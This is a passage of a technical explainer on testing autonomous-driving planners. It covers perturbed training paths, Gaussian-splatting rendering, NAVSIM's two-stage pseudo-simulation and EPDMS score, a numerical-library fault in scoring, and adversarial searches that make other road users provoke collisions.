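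The measurement has to cover the whole outline of the car. In the kerb example, the car is 2 metres wide and its centre is 2.6 metres from the kerb on the human's path. The largest shift puts the car's side 80 centimetres over the kerb, but its centre is still 20 centimetres inside the road, so a check on the centre alone would pass all four paths.

Software must also recalculate the heading at every point. At the steepest part of the largest shift, the path runs at about 20 degrees to the kerb. A 4.8-metre car pointing along the path there reaches 75 centimetres farther towards the kerb than one that keeps the human's heading, so copying the human's headings would make the measured margin wrong by that amount.

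A car can also go farther over the kerb between two points than at either of them. At 10 metres per second, the first two points are 5 and 10 metres ahead. In the slight departure, the car is 16 centimetres over the kerb at the second point, where it is parallel to the kerb again. Just before that point, its nose still points outwards, and its front corner would be about 37 centimetres over if the car followed the drawn curve exactly. A simulation with ten steps a second checks the car every metre at this speed, so it would detect the difference.

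These checks should leave few wrong labels, but Li and colleagues do not report how many paths they dropped, or how many drawn violations turned out to be safe after tracking. They give only the number of samples added to the training data, about 437,000. That number doesn't show what share of paths passed these checks, because the method also drops paths for other reasons, such as the limit on length.

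### Other ways to displace a path

Displacing a path to a set margin takes more work than the alternatives, and it produces only the violations that the engineers thought of.

| Method | Coverage | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random displacement | Broad, but few paths close to a boundary | Varies, so engineers need to filter out sharp bends | Low: one draw per path |
| Displacement to a set margin | Narrow, with examples on both sides of each chosen boundary | Good at low speed, poorer when a short ramp forces a violent swerve | Higher: many trial simulations, plus a map and the positions of other vehicles |
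| Speed changes | Late braking and collisions along the route, but not drifting off it | Good if acceleration stays within normal limits | Low: the route stays the same |
| Random control inputs | Broadest, including mistakes that build up over time | The motion obeys the simulator's physics, but the behaviour may be unlike any real driver's | High: a full simulator has to run, and many runs may be uneventful |

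Random displacement wastes many samples. In the kerb example, if software draws sideways shifts evenly from 2.5 metres left to 2.5 metres right, only 8% of them put the car's side within 20 centimetres of the kerb.

Engineers can compensate by using many paths. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) trains a scorer on a fixed set of 16,384 paths, dense enough that some will probably fall near a boundary in most scenes. Larger sets take more work to label and score. A search with 100 trial shifts in each of two directions would need 200 simulations per scene. In *Judge, Then Drive*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined speed scaling, sideways offsets and deliberate collisions to turn 1.06 million recorded paths into 10.9 million altered ones.

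Engineers can give the simulated car random control inputs and let the simulator compute the path. *ReSim* (2025) does this in CARLA by drawing steering angles and speeds at random from fixed lists, so nobody decides in advance whether a run will end in a crash.

*SAFER* (2026) uses a more selective method. Its simulated drives alternate between normal phases and phases in which software corrupts the expert driver's commands by random amounts. At certain moments, the software also reverses the expert's decision for a few steps, for example by keeping the throttle on when the expert would brake for a hazard, and then returns control to the expert. A single run can therefore include both late braking and the attempt to recover from it. The data also include what the expert would have done in the situations these mistakes lead to, which a displaced path alone doesn't provide.

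### How much the designed paths helped

Li and colleagues tested whether the set margins were worth the extra work. They trained one scorer on the planner's own proposals, a second on those proposals plus the designed paths, and a third on the proposals plus the same number of random paths. The planners stayed the same. They report the results in EPDMS, the driving score of NAVSIM's second version. It runs from 0 to 100, and one serious violation can reduce a scene's score to zero.

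| Scorer's training data | DiffusionDrive | MeanFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's proposals only | 89.71 | 90.12 |
| With random paths | 89.72 | 90.22 |
| With designed paths | 90.05 | 90.41 |

Li and colleagues report gains of 0.4 and 0.3 points from the designed paths, calculated from rounded scores. The scores are averages of three training runs that varied by a few hundredths of a point, so the gains are probably real, though small. Random paths gave almost no gain on DiffusionDrive and about a third of the gain from designed paths on MeanFuser. Before training on any designed paths, the new scorer had already raised DiffusionDrive's original score by 1.4 points.

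On MeanFuser, the share of chosen paths with a collision or road departure fell from 3.70% to 3.35%, a reduction of about 42 of the 12,146 test scenes. Nearly all of the reduction came from road departures, which fell from 2.05% to 1.73%, while collisions fell from 1.70% to 1.65%. The sideways paths alone produced the whole improvement in road departures. Both planners also made slightly less progress and kept to their lanes slightly less well.

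## Testing perception and recovery from a perturbed position

Li and colleagues could label their altered paths using only a map and the positions of other vehicles. Testing whether a camera-based planner can recover also requires images from the displaced position. Engineers can warp the recorded images, draw the scene in a game engine, or reconstruct the recorded scene in 3D and render it from the new position. Each method adds errors that testers can mistake for planner errors.

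### Warped images and game engines

Warping moves the pixels of a real photograph to where they would appear from the new position. How far each pixel should move depends on the distance to the object it shows. When the camera moves a metre to the left, an object 10 metres ahead shifts 5.7 degrees to the right in the image, and one 20 metres ahead shifts 2.9 degrees. A photograph doesn't record distances, so the software has to assume them.

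Bojarski and colleagues' flat-ground assumption works for the road surface but distorts anything standing on it. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and a van is 10 metres ahead. A line from the camera through a point 75 centimetres up the van's rear would, if extended, reach the ground 20 metres away. The software treats the point as being that far away, so for a one-metre sideways shift it moves the point by 2.9 degrees instead of 5.7. The bottoms of the tyres move by the right amount while higher points on the van don't, so the van appears to lean, and it leans further as the shift grows. Warping also can't fill in anything the van was hiding.

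A game engine such as CARLA's has an exact model of every object, so it can draw the scene equally well from any position. But its images differ from photographs everywhere, and a detector trained on real images may miss a car because the engine draws it unrealistically. Copying a real street is also slow. As a compromise, the simulator in *GSAVS* (Wilson, 2024) runs in a conventional 3D engine but displays every vehicle and its surroundings with 3D Gaussian splatting, a reconstruction technique.

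### 3D Gaussian splatting

*Neural rendering* reconstructs a recorded scene so that software can produce images from new positions. Earlier methods stored the scene in a neural network and queried it at many points along the line of sight of every pixel. 3D Gaussian splatting, which dates from 2023, stores the scene as a large collection of soft-edged coloured blobs instead. People usually count it as neural rendering, although the basic method contains no neural network. It works as follows:

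1. **Locate the cameras.** Software works out where each camera was and which way it pointed for every image. Small errors matter here: an error of 0.1 degrees moves a road sign 50 metres away by 9 centimetres.
2. **Place the first blobs.** These usually start at points that the car's lidar measured. Each blob is a three-dimensional Gaussian with a centre, a size and orientation, an opacity and a colour, which can change with the viewing direction.
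3. **Render a recorded view.** Software projects the Gaussians onto the image, where each becomes a soft-edged ellipse, and blends them from near to far.
4. **Compare and adjust.** Software compares the result with the real photograph and adjusts every Gaussian to reduce the difference. It adds Gaussians where detail is missing and deletes those that are almost transparent. It repeats this thousands of times.
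5. **Move the camera.** Once the recorded views match, software renders the scene from the new position.

The blending in the third step follows the formula

C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ (1 − αⱼ), with the product over all Gaussians j in front of i

Here C is the colour of the pixel and cᵢ is the colour of Gaussian i. The Gaussian's strength at that pixel, αᵢ, is its opacity multiplied by exp(−d²/2), where d is the pixel's distance from the centre of the ellipse in standard deviations. If three Gaussians cover a pixel with strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, from nearest to farthest, the nearest contributes 60% of the colour, the next 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% and the farthest 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18%. Every step is differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change to any Gaussian would affect the match with the photograph.

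Moving vehicles have to be reconstructed separately from the background, because a car that was in a different place in every image would otherwise leave a blurred trail. *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the labelled boxes around vehicles to divide the lidar points into a static background and individual vehicles, then reconstructs each one separately so that a vehicle can be put at any position and heading. *Real2Sim* (2026) gives this ease of editing as an advantage of Gaussians over scenes stored in a neural network.

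Reconstruction still took Cao and colleagues one to two hours per scene for NAVSIM v2, which uses a variant of the technique.

### Why quality falls away from the recorded path

The software checks a reconstruction only against views from the recorded path, so a surface at the wrong distance can pass and still appear in the wrong place from anywhere else. Suppose a patch of the vehicle ahead is 10 metres away, but the reconstruction puts it at 12 metres along the same line of sight. The patch looks correct from the recorded position, but it is 0.5 degrees out of place from half a metre to the side, 0.9 degrees from one metre and 1.8 degrees from two metres. For a camera with 30 pixels per degree, those errors are about 14, 28 and 55 pixels.

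Objects straight ahead are particularly vulnerable to this because they hardly move sideways in the image as the car approaches, so the images contain little information about their distance. Lidar measures distance directly, which is one reason to start from lidar points. Lidar doesn't help with surfaces that no sensor recorded, such as the far side of a parked van, where the new view may show a hole or a smear.

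Published image-quality scores often come from an easier task than rendering views away from the recorded path. Cao and colleagues tested their renderer on eight scenes with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, where lower is better. It scored 0.253, compared with 0.354 for an earlier method called Street Gaussians. Without the corrections to the camera positions, it scored 0.322. However, the test images were every other frame from the recorded path, so at 10 metres per second each was a metre from the training images before and after it. The scores therefore measure how well the renderer fills gaps along the path, not how well it renders views two metres to the side.

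Developers limit image errors by restricting the offset and discarding poor reconstructions. Cao and colleagues keep the offset within two metres and drop recordings with water droplets or flare on the lens, and scenes that look bad after reconstruction. Tian and colleagues set a threshold of 27 decibels on a standard measure of image error, equivalent to a typical error of about 4.5% of the brightness range. These filters make the remaining images more trustworthy but also remove some of the conditions in which cameras work worst.

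### Lidar from a new position

Lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Moving the recorded points to fit a new sensor position takes only simple geometry, but the result differs from what a sensor there would have measured. If the edge of a parked van is 10 metres ahead, moving the sensor a metre to one side uncovers a strip a metre wide at a distance of 20 metres. The recorded data have no points in that strip, even if a pedestrian was standing there.

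A renderer avoids part of this problem by calculating where simulated lidar beams would hit surfaces in a reconstructed scene. It must also predict which beams would not return, for example from glass. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites one such method, LiDAR-RT, which traces beams through a scene made of Gaussians. NAVSIM's perturbed test does not use lidar, so its results concern only cameras. Tian and colleagues had to remove the lidar inputs from their planners to run it.

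### Telling a rendering fault from a perception fault

Suppose a planner starts a metre to the left of the recorded path and drives into a parked van. The rendered image may have shown the van badly, the perception software may have missed a clearly visible van, or the planner may have had the van's correct position and steered into it anyway. Engineers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. The invented results below are for a detector tested on 100 labelled vehicles, all visible from every position.

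| Image | Vehicles found |
|---|---|
| Real photograph | 95 |
| Rendered from the same position | 93 |
| Rendered from 0.5 m to the left | 92 |
| Rendered from 1 m to the left | 90 |
| Rendered from 2 m to the left | 71 |

The photograph and the first rendered image show the same scene from the same place, so any difference between them must come from the renderer. Engineers should compare individual vehicles as well as totals, because a fall from 95 to 93 detections could mean that the detector lost five vehicles and found three others. The shifted positions have no photograph, but engineers can still check detections against the labels, because software can calculate where each vehicle is relative to the camera's new position.

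The sharp fall between one and two metres needs more investigation. Either the images got much worse or the detector works poorly from the new angle. Inspecting the images may show which. If another recorded car took a different path along the same street, engineers can also render the view from its position and compare the result with the photograph it took there, at least for the buildings, road and other fixed objects.

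Engineers can test the planner on its own by replacing the detector's output with the labelled positions. If the car still hits the van, the fault is in the planner.

Cao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with LTF, a camera-only planner trained only on real images. LTF also produces an overhead map of the road, walkways and vehicles, so they could measure perception and planning separately. They scored the planned path with EPDMS and the map with *mean intersection over union* (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the three classes.

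| Images given to LTF | Map accuracy (mIoU) | Driving score (EPDMS) |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from the recorded position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, from the recorded position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, from perturbed positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering lowered map accuracy by 8.4 points but the driving score by only 1.3. Moving to the perturbed positions lowered map accuracy by another 0.7 points and the driving score by another 16.8. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the fall in driving score comes from the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar positions, not from flaws in the images.

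That is probably right for LTF, but two things weaken the conclusion. The map measure covers large areas and doesn't include pedestrians, so it could miss a small but important error, such as a blurred cyclist. The last two rows also differ in more than camera position, because the perturbed views come from four seconds later in the scene, when a safe path may be harder to find, and are scored under stricter rules.

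### How NAVSIM chooses the starting positions

Cao and colleagues' method, *pseudo-simulation*, imitates a closed loop with images rendered in advance. In Stage 1, the planner starts from a real recorded moment and plans four seconds ahead, as in NAVSIM's first version. In Stage 2, it receives rendered images from several positions that a car might have reached by then, and plans another four seconds from each.

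The benchmark uses the same starting positions for every planner, spaced around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. The positions are half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on either side. They are five metres apart along the road, from the car's shortest stopping distance to the farthest it could have travelled, assuming acceleration and braking of up to 4 metres per second squared. A car that begins at 10 metres per second could stop within 12.5 metres or travel up to 72 metres, which gives 12 rows of nine positions.

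The filters remove most of these candidates. Each position needs a heading and a plausible past motion, which the software copies from the closest match in a collection of human drives. It rejects matches that differ from the human driver in the scene by more than 1 metre per second in speed, 1 metre per second squared in acceleration or 20 degrees in heading. It also removes positions that already involve a collision, a road departure, wrong-way driving or running a red light. If fewer than five positions remain, it drops the scene. About 12 positions per real scene remained in the set that Cao and colleagues used to check the method.

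The test therefore covers only recovery before a violation. A car may start close to the kerb and pointing towards it, but never with a wheel already over it. It also never starts with the extreme headings, up to 60 degrees off the path, that ChauffeurNet's method could produce.

The four-second delay gives the car a believable history, which many planners need as input, and gives other vehicles time to respond to its new position. Those vehicles follow a rule that keeps them a safe distance from whatever is ahead. Pedestrians repeat their recorded movements.

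### The EPDMS score

NAVSIM scores each four-second path with EPDMS, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score. It combines nine checks:

| Check | What it measures | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting a road user, ½ for hitting another object | Multiplies |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 0 if any part of the car leaves the drivable area | Multiplies |
| Driving direction (DDC) | ½ for at least 2 m of travel in an oncoming lane within one second, 0 for 6 m or more | Multiplies |
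| Traffic lights (TLC) | 0 for entering on red | Multiplies |
| Progress (EP) | Distance along the route, relative to a reference planner | Weight 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car would soon hit something at its current speed and heading | Weight 5 |
| Lane keeping (LK) | 0 for staying more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for 2 s, except at junctions | Weight 2 |
| Comfort with history (HC) | 0 if the plan doesn't follow smoothly from the car's past motion | Weight 2 |
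| Comfort between plans (EC) | 0 if plans from successive moments differ too much in acceleration or turning | Weight 2 |

The formula is

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

and the published scores multiply the result by 100.

Suppose a car starts 1.2 metres to the right of the lane centre. It makes 90% of the reference planner's progress and passes every check except lane keeping, which it fails because it takes more than two seconds to get back within half a metre of the centre. Its score is (4.5 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.84, or 84 out of 100. If one corner of the car crosses the kerb by 10 centimetres at any moment during the recovery, DAC and the whole score become 0. If the car stays on the road but hits a traffic cone, NC is ½ and the score is 42.

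However, NAVSIM gives the planner full marks on any check where the human driver in the recording also scored zero. This exemption keeps wrong labels and justified manoeuvres, such as crossing the centre line to pass a parked lorry, from counting against the planner. The exemption applies often. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) finds that the human driver fails the lane-keeping check in at least 1,496 of the 12,146 real scenes in navtest, NAVSIM's ordinary test set.

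According to *CodeWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the exemption doesn't apply to the rendered scenes in Stage 2. No human drove from those positions, so there is no human driving to compare the planner's with. Scores would therefore tend to fall from Stage 1 to Stage 2 even if the planner drove equally well in both.

### Weighting the starting positions

A planner that stays in the middle of the lane shouldn't lose marks for failing to recover from a position it would never reach. Each Stage 2 score therefore has a weight that depends on how far its starting position is from the point where the planner's own Stage 1 path ended. With dᵢ as that distance, s₁ as the Stage 1 score and s₂,ᵢ as the Stage 2 score from position i,

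wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²), where σ² = 0.1 m²

combined score = s₁ × (Σᵢ wᵢ s₂,ᵢ) / (Σᵢ wᵢ)

Suppose the planner's path ends 0.1 metres to the left of the human's endpoint. The central starting position is 0.1 metres from the planner's endpoint and gets 60% of the total weight. The positions half a metre to the left and right of the centre get 28% and 10%, and all the others together get less than 2%. If the planner scores 0.9 from the centre, 0.8 from the left and 0 from everywhere else, its Stage 2 score is 0.77. With a Stage 1 score of 0.9, its combined score is 0.69.

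Because the weighting is narrow, a large displacement affects the combined score only if the planner drifts that far by itself. Whether a planner can recover from 1.5 metres off course is better judged from the result at that position, since the combined score may give it almost no weight. The match is also approximate because the rows are five metres apart along the road. The path may end up to 2.5 metres in front of or behind the nearest row, and that row will still get nearly all the weight.

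Cao and colleagues tried wider weightings, simple averages and other ways of combining the stages. They kept the version that agreed best with closed-loop simulation.

### What happens on navhard

The public test set for pseudo-simulation, *navhard*, contains difficult scenes such as dense traffic and turns across oncoming vehicles. Cao and colleagues report that it has 450 real and 5,462 rendered scenes, and Chen and colleagues report the same total of 5,912. Tian and colleagues report 244 real and 4,164 rendered scenes, but Cao and colleagues give those numbers for a different set, which they used to compare pseudo-simulation with closed-loop driving.

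Tian and colleagues measured how planners trained only on real recordings perform in each stage. LTF produces a single path, DiffusionDrive proposes several, and GTRS-Dense chooses from a large fixed set. The table also includes PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives a map and the true positions of other road users instead of images. Each cell gives the Stage 1 score followed by the Stage 2 score.

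| Planner | Stage score | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 61.3 → 39.2 | 97.3 → 79.4 | 80.2 → 69.0 | 92.9 → 47.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 66.7 → 40.5 | 96.8 → 80.1 | 86.0 → 72.8 | 96.7 → 46.4 |
| GTRS-Dense (V2-99) | 70.4 → 58.5 | 98.9 → 89.9 | 94.9 → 90.5 | 93.8 → 56.0 |
| PDM-Closed | – | 94.4 → 88.1 | 98.8 → 90.6 | 99.3 → 73.7 |

PDM-Closed does worse in Stage 2 although it never receives an image, so rendering alone can't explain why the other planners also do worse there. Its lane-keeping score falls the most. Some cars start up to two metres from the lane centre, and a car that takes more than two seconds to return fails the check even if it otherwise drives well. Stage 2 also lacks the exemption for human failures, which probably contributes to the drop.

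PDM-Closed also helps estimate how much of the drop in scores comes from the harder positions themselves. Its collision score drops by 6.3 points and LTF's by 17.9. If the positions lowered both planners' scores equally, they would account for about a third of LTF's drop. On the drivable area, the drops are 8.2 and 11.2 points, so the positions would account for nearly three-quarters. The rest could come from the images, from perception or from planning in unfamiliar positions. These estimates are rough because the two planners have different weaknesses. GTRS-Dense lost less than PDM-Closed on the drivable area.

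GTRS-Dense lost about 12 points between the stages, roughly half as much as the others. A likely reason is that its training included scores for thousands of paths that no human would take, so it had learned something about bad positions and what they lead to. Its large image network, V2-99, doesn't explain the difference, because a version with the same smaller image network as LTF and DiffusionDrive fell by a similar amount, from 67.1 to 55.8.

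A planner that does better from recorded positions (Stage 1) may not recover better from perturbed ones (Stage 2), so testing only Stage 1 can miss a decline in recovery. *VITAL* (2026) describes a planner whose Stage 1 score rose from 82.3 to 83.3 after additional training, while its Stage 2 score fell from 47.1 to 46.2.

The combined scores are 24.4 for LTF, 27.5 for DiffusionDrive and 41.9 for GTRS-Dense. They are low because the metric multiplies the scores from two stages. A planner that scored 70 in every scene of both stages would get 49.

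### When the scoring software fails

A test can also go wrong after the planner has produced its path. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, scored one planner's published navhard output twice with the same NAVSIM code but different versions of standard numerical libraries. The output scored 41.7 with one set of libraries, matching the published result, and 0 with the other.

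The fault is in the step that estimates the car's speed from the planned points. With the affected libraries, it became unstable and could send the simulated car kilometres off the road. Wei and colleagues found that the simulation went wrong in at least 99.8% of the 512 rendered scenes they checked.

On navtest, the same fault produced scores that looked believable. The simulation also moved the human driver's path off the road, which triggered the exemption for human failures and gave every planner full marks on the road and lane checks. As a result, a planner that drove straight ahead with no information about other road users scored 79.6, while the human drives scored 74.0. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the planner scored 13.3 and the human drives scored 88.9.

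An easy way to check any driving score is to compute it for both the human drives and a planner that ignores traffic. If the planner scores higher, something is wrong with the scoring.

### Current scores

Cao and colleagues run a public leaderboard for navhard, partly to avoid differences of this kind. Its results in March 2026 included:

| Planner | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 11.4 |
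| Small network that receives only the car's own motion | 14.1 |
| LTF | 25.1 |
| NavFormer, with cameras facing all round | 34.1 |
| ZTRS, trained on simulator scores without imitation | 48.1 |
| SimScale's entry, trained partly on rendered views | 53.2 |
| DrivoR | 54.5 |
| PDM-Closed, with true positions instead of images | 56.6 |

Camera-based planners had therefore nearly matched PDM-Closed, which receives perfect information. The small gap reflects PDM-Closed's weaknesses as much as the camera-based planners' strengths, since its comfort scores are poor. Only 36% of its Stage 1 plans were consistent with the plan from the previous moment. Its score also varies between publications. Tian and colleagues report 51.3, and the difference is larger than the gaps between most of the leading entries.

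In November 2026, Chen and colleagues raised DrivoR's score from 54.56 to 56.70 without retraining it. DrivoR proposes 64 paths and picks one. Chen and colleagues simulated how the car would follow each path and added a bonus for those that fitted smoothly with the previous plan. The planner received the same images and proposed the same paths as before, so the gain doesn't come from better perception. Chen and colleagues' own planner, CodeWAM, scored 50.6, and *EponaX* (2026) reports 48.3 for another new planner.

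A planner can also score high by driving slowly. In Stage 1, ZTRS made 66.6% of the reference progress and LTF made 84.1%. A planner gains by being cautious because a single violation reduces the score to zero, and progress makes up only five-sixteenths of the weighted part.

### How well the scores predict driving

Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners' combined pseudo-simulation scores with their scores from eight seconds of closed-loop driving in nuPlan. The correlation was 0.89, so the pseudo-simulation score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores. A single-stage test had a correlation of 0.83 and accounted for about 70%. Pseudo-simulation also required about 13 planner runs per scene, compared with 80 for closed-loop simulation, and its runs can be done in parallel.

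All 83 planners received the true positions of objects instead of images, because nuPlan can't produce camera views. The comparison therefore supports the choice of starting positions and the weighting but doesn't test the rendering. It also left out traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between plans, which nuPlan doesn't score in the same way.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares planners that do use sensors, although with NAVSIM's older one-stage score. Across eight planners, that score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score. It ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, where slow driving is penalized more. NAVSIM's progress score correlated more strongly with closed-loop results than its collision score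 did (0.83 versus 0.45), probably because all eight planners avoided nearly all collisions on NAVSIM.

Simulators such as HUGSIM and AlpaSim need no prediction because they render new images after every move. Chen and colleagues describe HUGSIM's score as the share of the route completed multiplied by the average quality of the plans along the way, so a car that completes 60% of the route with an average quality of 0.8 scores 48. Errors can build up over many seconds, which pseudo-simulation only approximates. The car can also stray so far from the recorded path that the images deteriorate, so testers need to check the camera images from just before a failure.

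Cao and colleagues make no claim about real roads. *EponaX* gives a little evidence about them, from tests of several versions of one planner on navhard and on a 20-kilometre route in Shanghai. A version that received the car's current action as an input scored 39.1 on navhard, and a version without that input scored 40.8. On the road, the safety driver had to intervene 63 times with the first version and 8 times with the second. The first tended to continue whatever it was doing, and it moved off properly at only 13.3% of opportunities, compared with 91.5% for the second. Wen and colleagues illustrated the same weakness with a car waiting at a red light.

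Changing how the planner read its image network had an even larger effect. One version scored 39.8 on navhard and needed 76 interventions, while the other scored 40.3 and needed 9. Each version drove only one lap, in varying traffic, but chance is unlikely to explain differences of that size. Navhard ranked the versions correctly in both comparisons, but less than two points separated a planner that could drive the route with occasional help from one that needed help about every 300 metres.

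## Perturbing other road users to force a conflict

Unlike NAVSIM's perturbed test, which displaces the ego vehicle, an avoidance test perturbs another road user. Engineers can write such conflicts by hand, but they will then find only the failures they thought to look for. Software can instead search for a path that makes a particular planner crash. Researchers usually call the road user whose path the software alters the *adversary* or *attacker*.

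### The search as an optimisation problem

Most methods minimise some version of

D(τ, e(τ)) + λ R(τ) + μ U(τ)

Here τ is the attacker's path and e(τ) is the path the ego vehicle takes in response. D measures how far apart the two vehicles stay, so a small value means a near miss or a collision. R penalises the attacker for leaving the road or hitting a third vehicle. U measures how unlikely τ is, for example as −ln p(τ), where p(τ) is the probability of τ under a model of ordinary traffic. λ and μ weight the penalties. The software usually uses the bicycle model to compute τ from steering and acceleration.

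The weights can determine whether the test produces a crash. Suppose a van in the next lane can either make an ordinary lane change, which has a probability of 1 in 10 and stays 3 metres from the ego vehicle, or swerve hard, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and hits it. With R at zero for both and μ at 0.5, the lane change totals 3 + 0.5 × 2.3 = 4.2 and the swerve 0 + 0.5 × 6.9 = 3.5, so the search picks the swerve, which has the lower total. With μ at 1, the totals are 5.3 and 6.9, and it picks the harmless lane change.

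### From trial and error to likely paths

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) tests whole driving systems, including the perception software that reads the lidar. It changes a nearby vehicle's starting state, acceleration and curvature, then edits the recorded lidar data to match. It removes the reflections from the vehicle's old position and fills in the background that the vehicle had hidden. It then adds simulated reflections at the new position and deletes the real points behind them.

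Every trial runs the complete driving system, so the search has to work with few trials. Wang and colleagues' best option was Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. With 75 trials per scene, it made the P3 planner collide in 28.5% of scenes, while a genetic algorithm reached 23.3% with 1,600 trials. Across four driving systems, the method raised the collision rate from 9–20% to 25–42%. These tests were open-loop, meaning that each system planned once, five seconds ahead, and could not revise its plan when the attacker moved.

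A path built only from steering and acceleration may be physically possible but unlike anything a driver would do. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this with STRIVE, a method from *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. They trained a traffic model that represents each road user's next six seconds of motion as a short list of numbers, called a *latent* code. A decoder turns the codes for everyone in the scene into paths. The search changes the codes instead of the paths, and because the decoder learned from real traffic, most codes produce fairly ordinary driving.

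STRIVE adjusts all the other road users together, without choosing an attacker in advance, and puts most of the weight on whichever is closest to hitting the ego vehicle. It also relaxes the plausibility penalty for the attacker. The traffic model had learned from recordings without collisions, and Rempe and colleagues found that with a strong penalty the attacker could hardly ever reach its target.

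Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, returned to steering and acceleration commands but searched them more efficiently. Twenty seconds of driving at four steps a second takes 160 numbers per attacker, which is a lot to adjust by trial and error. Because the bicycle model is differentiable, software can calculate how each command would change the distance to the ego vehicle and adjust all of them at once. The calculation ignores how the ego vehicle would respond, but KING then reruns the simulation in closed loop, with the planner responding. With the same computing time, KING found collisions in 82.5% of CARLA scenarios, compared with 68.3% for the best trial-and-error method. Including the planner's response in the calculation took longer per step and lowered the figure to 75.8%.

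Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, avoided optimising a path altogether. A motion predictor proposes 32 paths for the attacker, each with a probability. The software compares them with the ego vehicle's five most recent drives through the same scene and picks the path with the highest value of

probability of the path × chance that it hits the ego vehicle

A gentle cut-in with a probability of 0.05 that would have hit two of five equally likely ego paths scores 0.02. A swerve with a probability of 0.01 that would have hit all five scores 0.01, so the search selects the cut-in. The score has no weight to tune, but a path that never hits the ego vehicle scores zero, however likely it is. The search takes about 3 seconds per scene, compared with 153 seconds for STRIVE in the same experiment, so it is fast enough to create new attacks during training.

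| Method | What the search changes | Planner tested | Collisions in unaltered scenes | Collisions after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | One vehicle's acceleration and curvature | P3, which uses lidar | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| STRIVE | Latent codes of all other road users | Rule-based, follows lanes | 1.2% | 27.4% |
| KING | Steering and acceleration of one to four vehicles | AIM-BEV, which uses an overhead image | – | 82.5% |
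| CAT | Choice among 32 predicted paths | Trained by reinforcement learning | 14% | 69% |

These rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the planners, scenes and time limits all differ. STRIVE caused collisions in 27.4% of scenes in its own paper. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on scenes they had chosen for complex interactions, it caused collisions in 66–85% of them, depending on the planner.

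Engineers also cannot use a single set of attacks to compare planners. P3 collided in 32.0% of the scenes that Wang and colleagues created to defeat it, but in only 7–14% of those created to defeat the other three systems. Attacks designed for one planner will tend to make the others look safer by comparison.

### What retraining on the collisions achieved

All four groups used the collisions they found to improve a planner. The planners crashed less often afterwards, but comparisons with other kinds of extra training show that the attacks caused only part of the improvement.

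Hanselmann and colleagues collected about 300 scenarios in which AIM-BEV crashed and kept a fifth of them for testing, so its initial collision rate on the test set was 100%. Further training on regular traffic alone reduced the rate to 57.1%, and training that also included safe drives through the other scenarios reduced it to 28.6%. The attackers in the test scenarios repeat fixed paths chosen to hit the original planner, so a retrained planner may escape just by arriving half a second earlier, without having learned anything about avoiding collisions. The results on CARLA's hand-written intersection scenarios are more convincing because those weren't designed to make AIM-BEV crash. Training that included the safe drives reduced the collision rate there from 17.5% to 8.1%, while the rate after further training on regular traffic alone was 19.5%.

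Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison using difficult scenes from real recordings. Training on those scenes reduced P3's collision rate under attack from 32.0% to 21.1%, while training on AdvSim's scenes reduced it to 17.7%. The unperturbed scenes therefore produced about three-quarters of the improvement that AdvSim's did.

CAT's test was stricter in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues created new attacks against each retrained planner. The planner crashed in 43.3% of attacked scenes after ordinary training and 28.2% after training with CAT. In recorded traffic, the crash rate fell from 19.9% to 13.4%, and the planner completed about as much of its route as before. Training with attacks generated by simple rules also reduced crashes in recorded traffic, to 15.6%, but it made the planner so cautious that its route completion fell from 73% to 62%.

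Rempe and colleagues tuned the settings of their rule-based planner rather than retraining a network. Tuning on attacks as well as normal traffic cut the collision rate in attacked scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in normal traffic from 4.6% to 6.0%. Adding a second group of settings, which the planner switched to when a learned classifier detected danger, brought the normal rate back to 4.6%, with a rate of 54.3% under attack. Tuning couldn't prevent many of the remaining collisions because the planner couldn't change lanes, which may be the most useful finding for a developer.

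### A crash that no driver could have prevented

A search that rewards collisions will happily find ones that are impossible to avoid. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a van cuts in and stops dead 20 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle needs

15 × 1 + 15² / (2 × 7) = 15 + 16.1 ≈ 31 metres

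The car therefore can't avoid the van by braking alone, and hits it at about 12 metres per second. Steering hardly helps, because at a constant speed the car reaches the van after 1.33 seconds, which leaves a third of a second to steer after the reaction time. A sideways acceleration of 7 metres per second squared moves the car only 40 centimetres in that time.

The result depends heavily on the reaction time. A system that starts braking after 0.2 seconds needs 19 metres to stop, which is just enough. A tester would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the standard is what a machine could physically do or what it is reasonable to demand of it.

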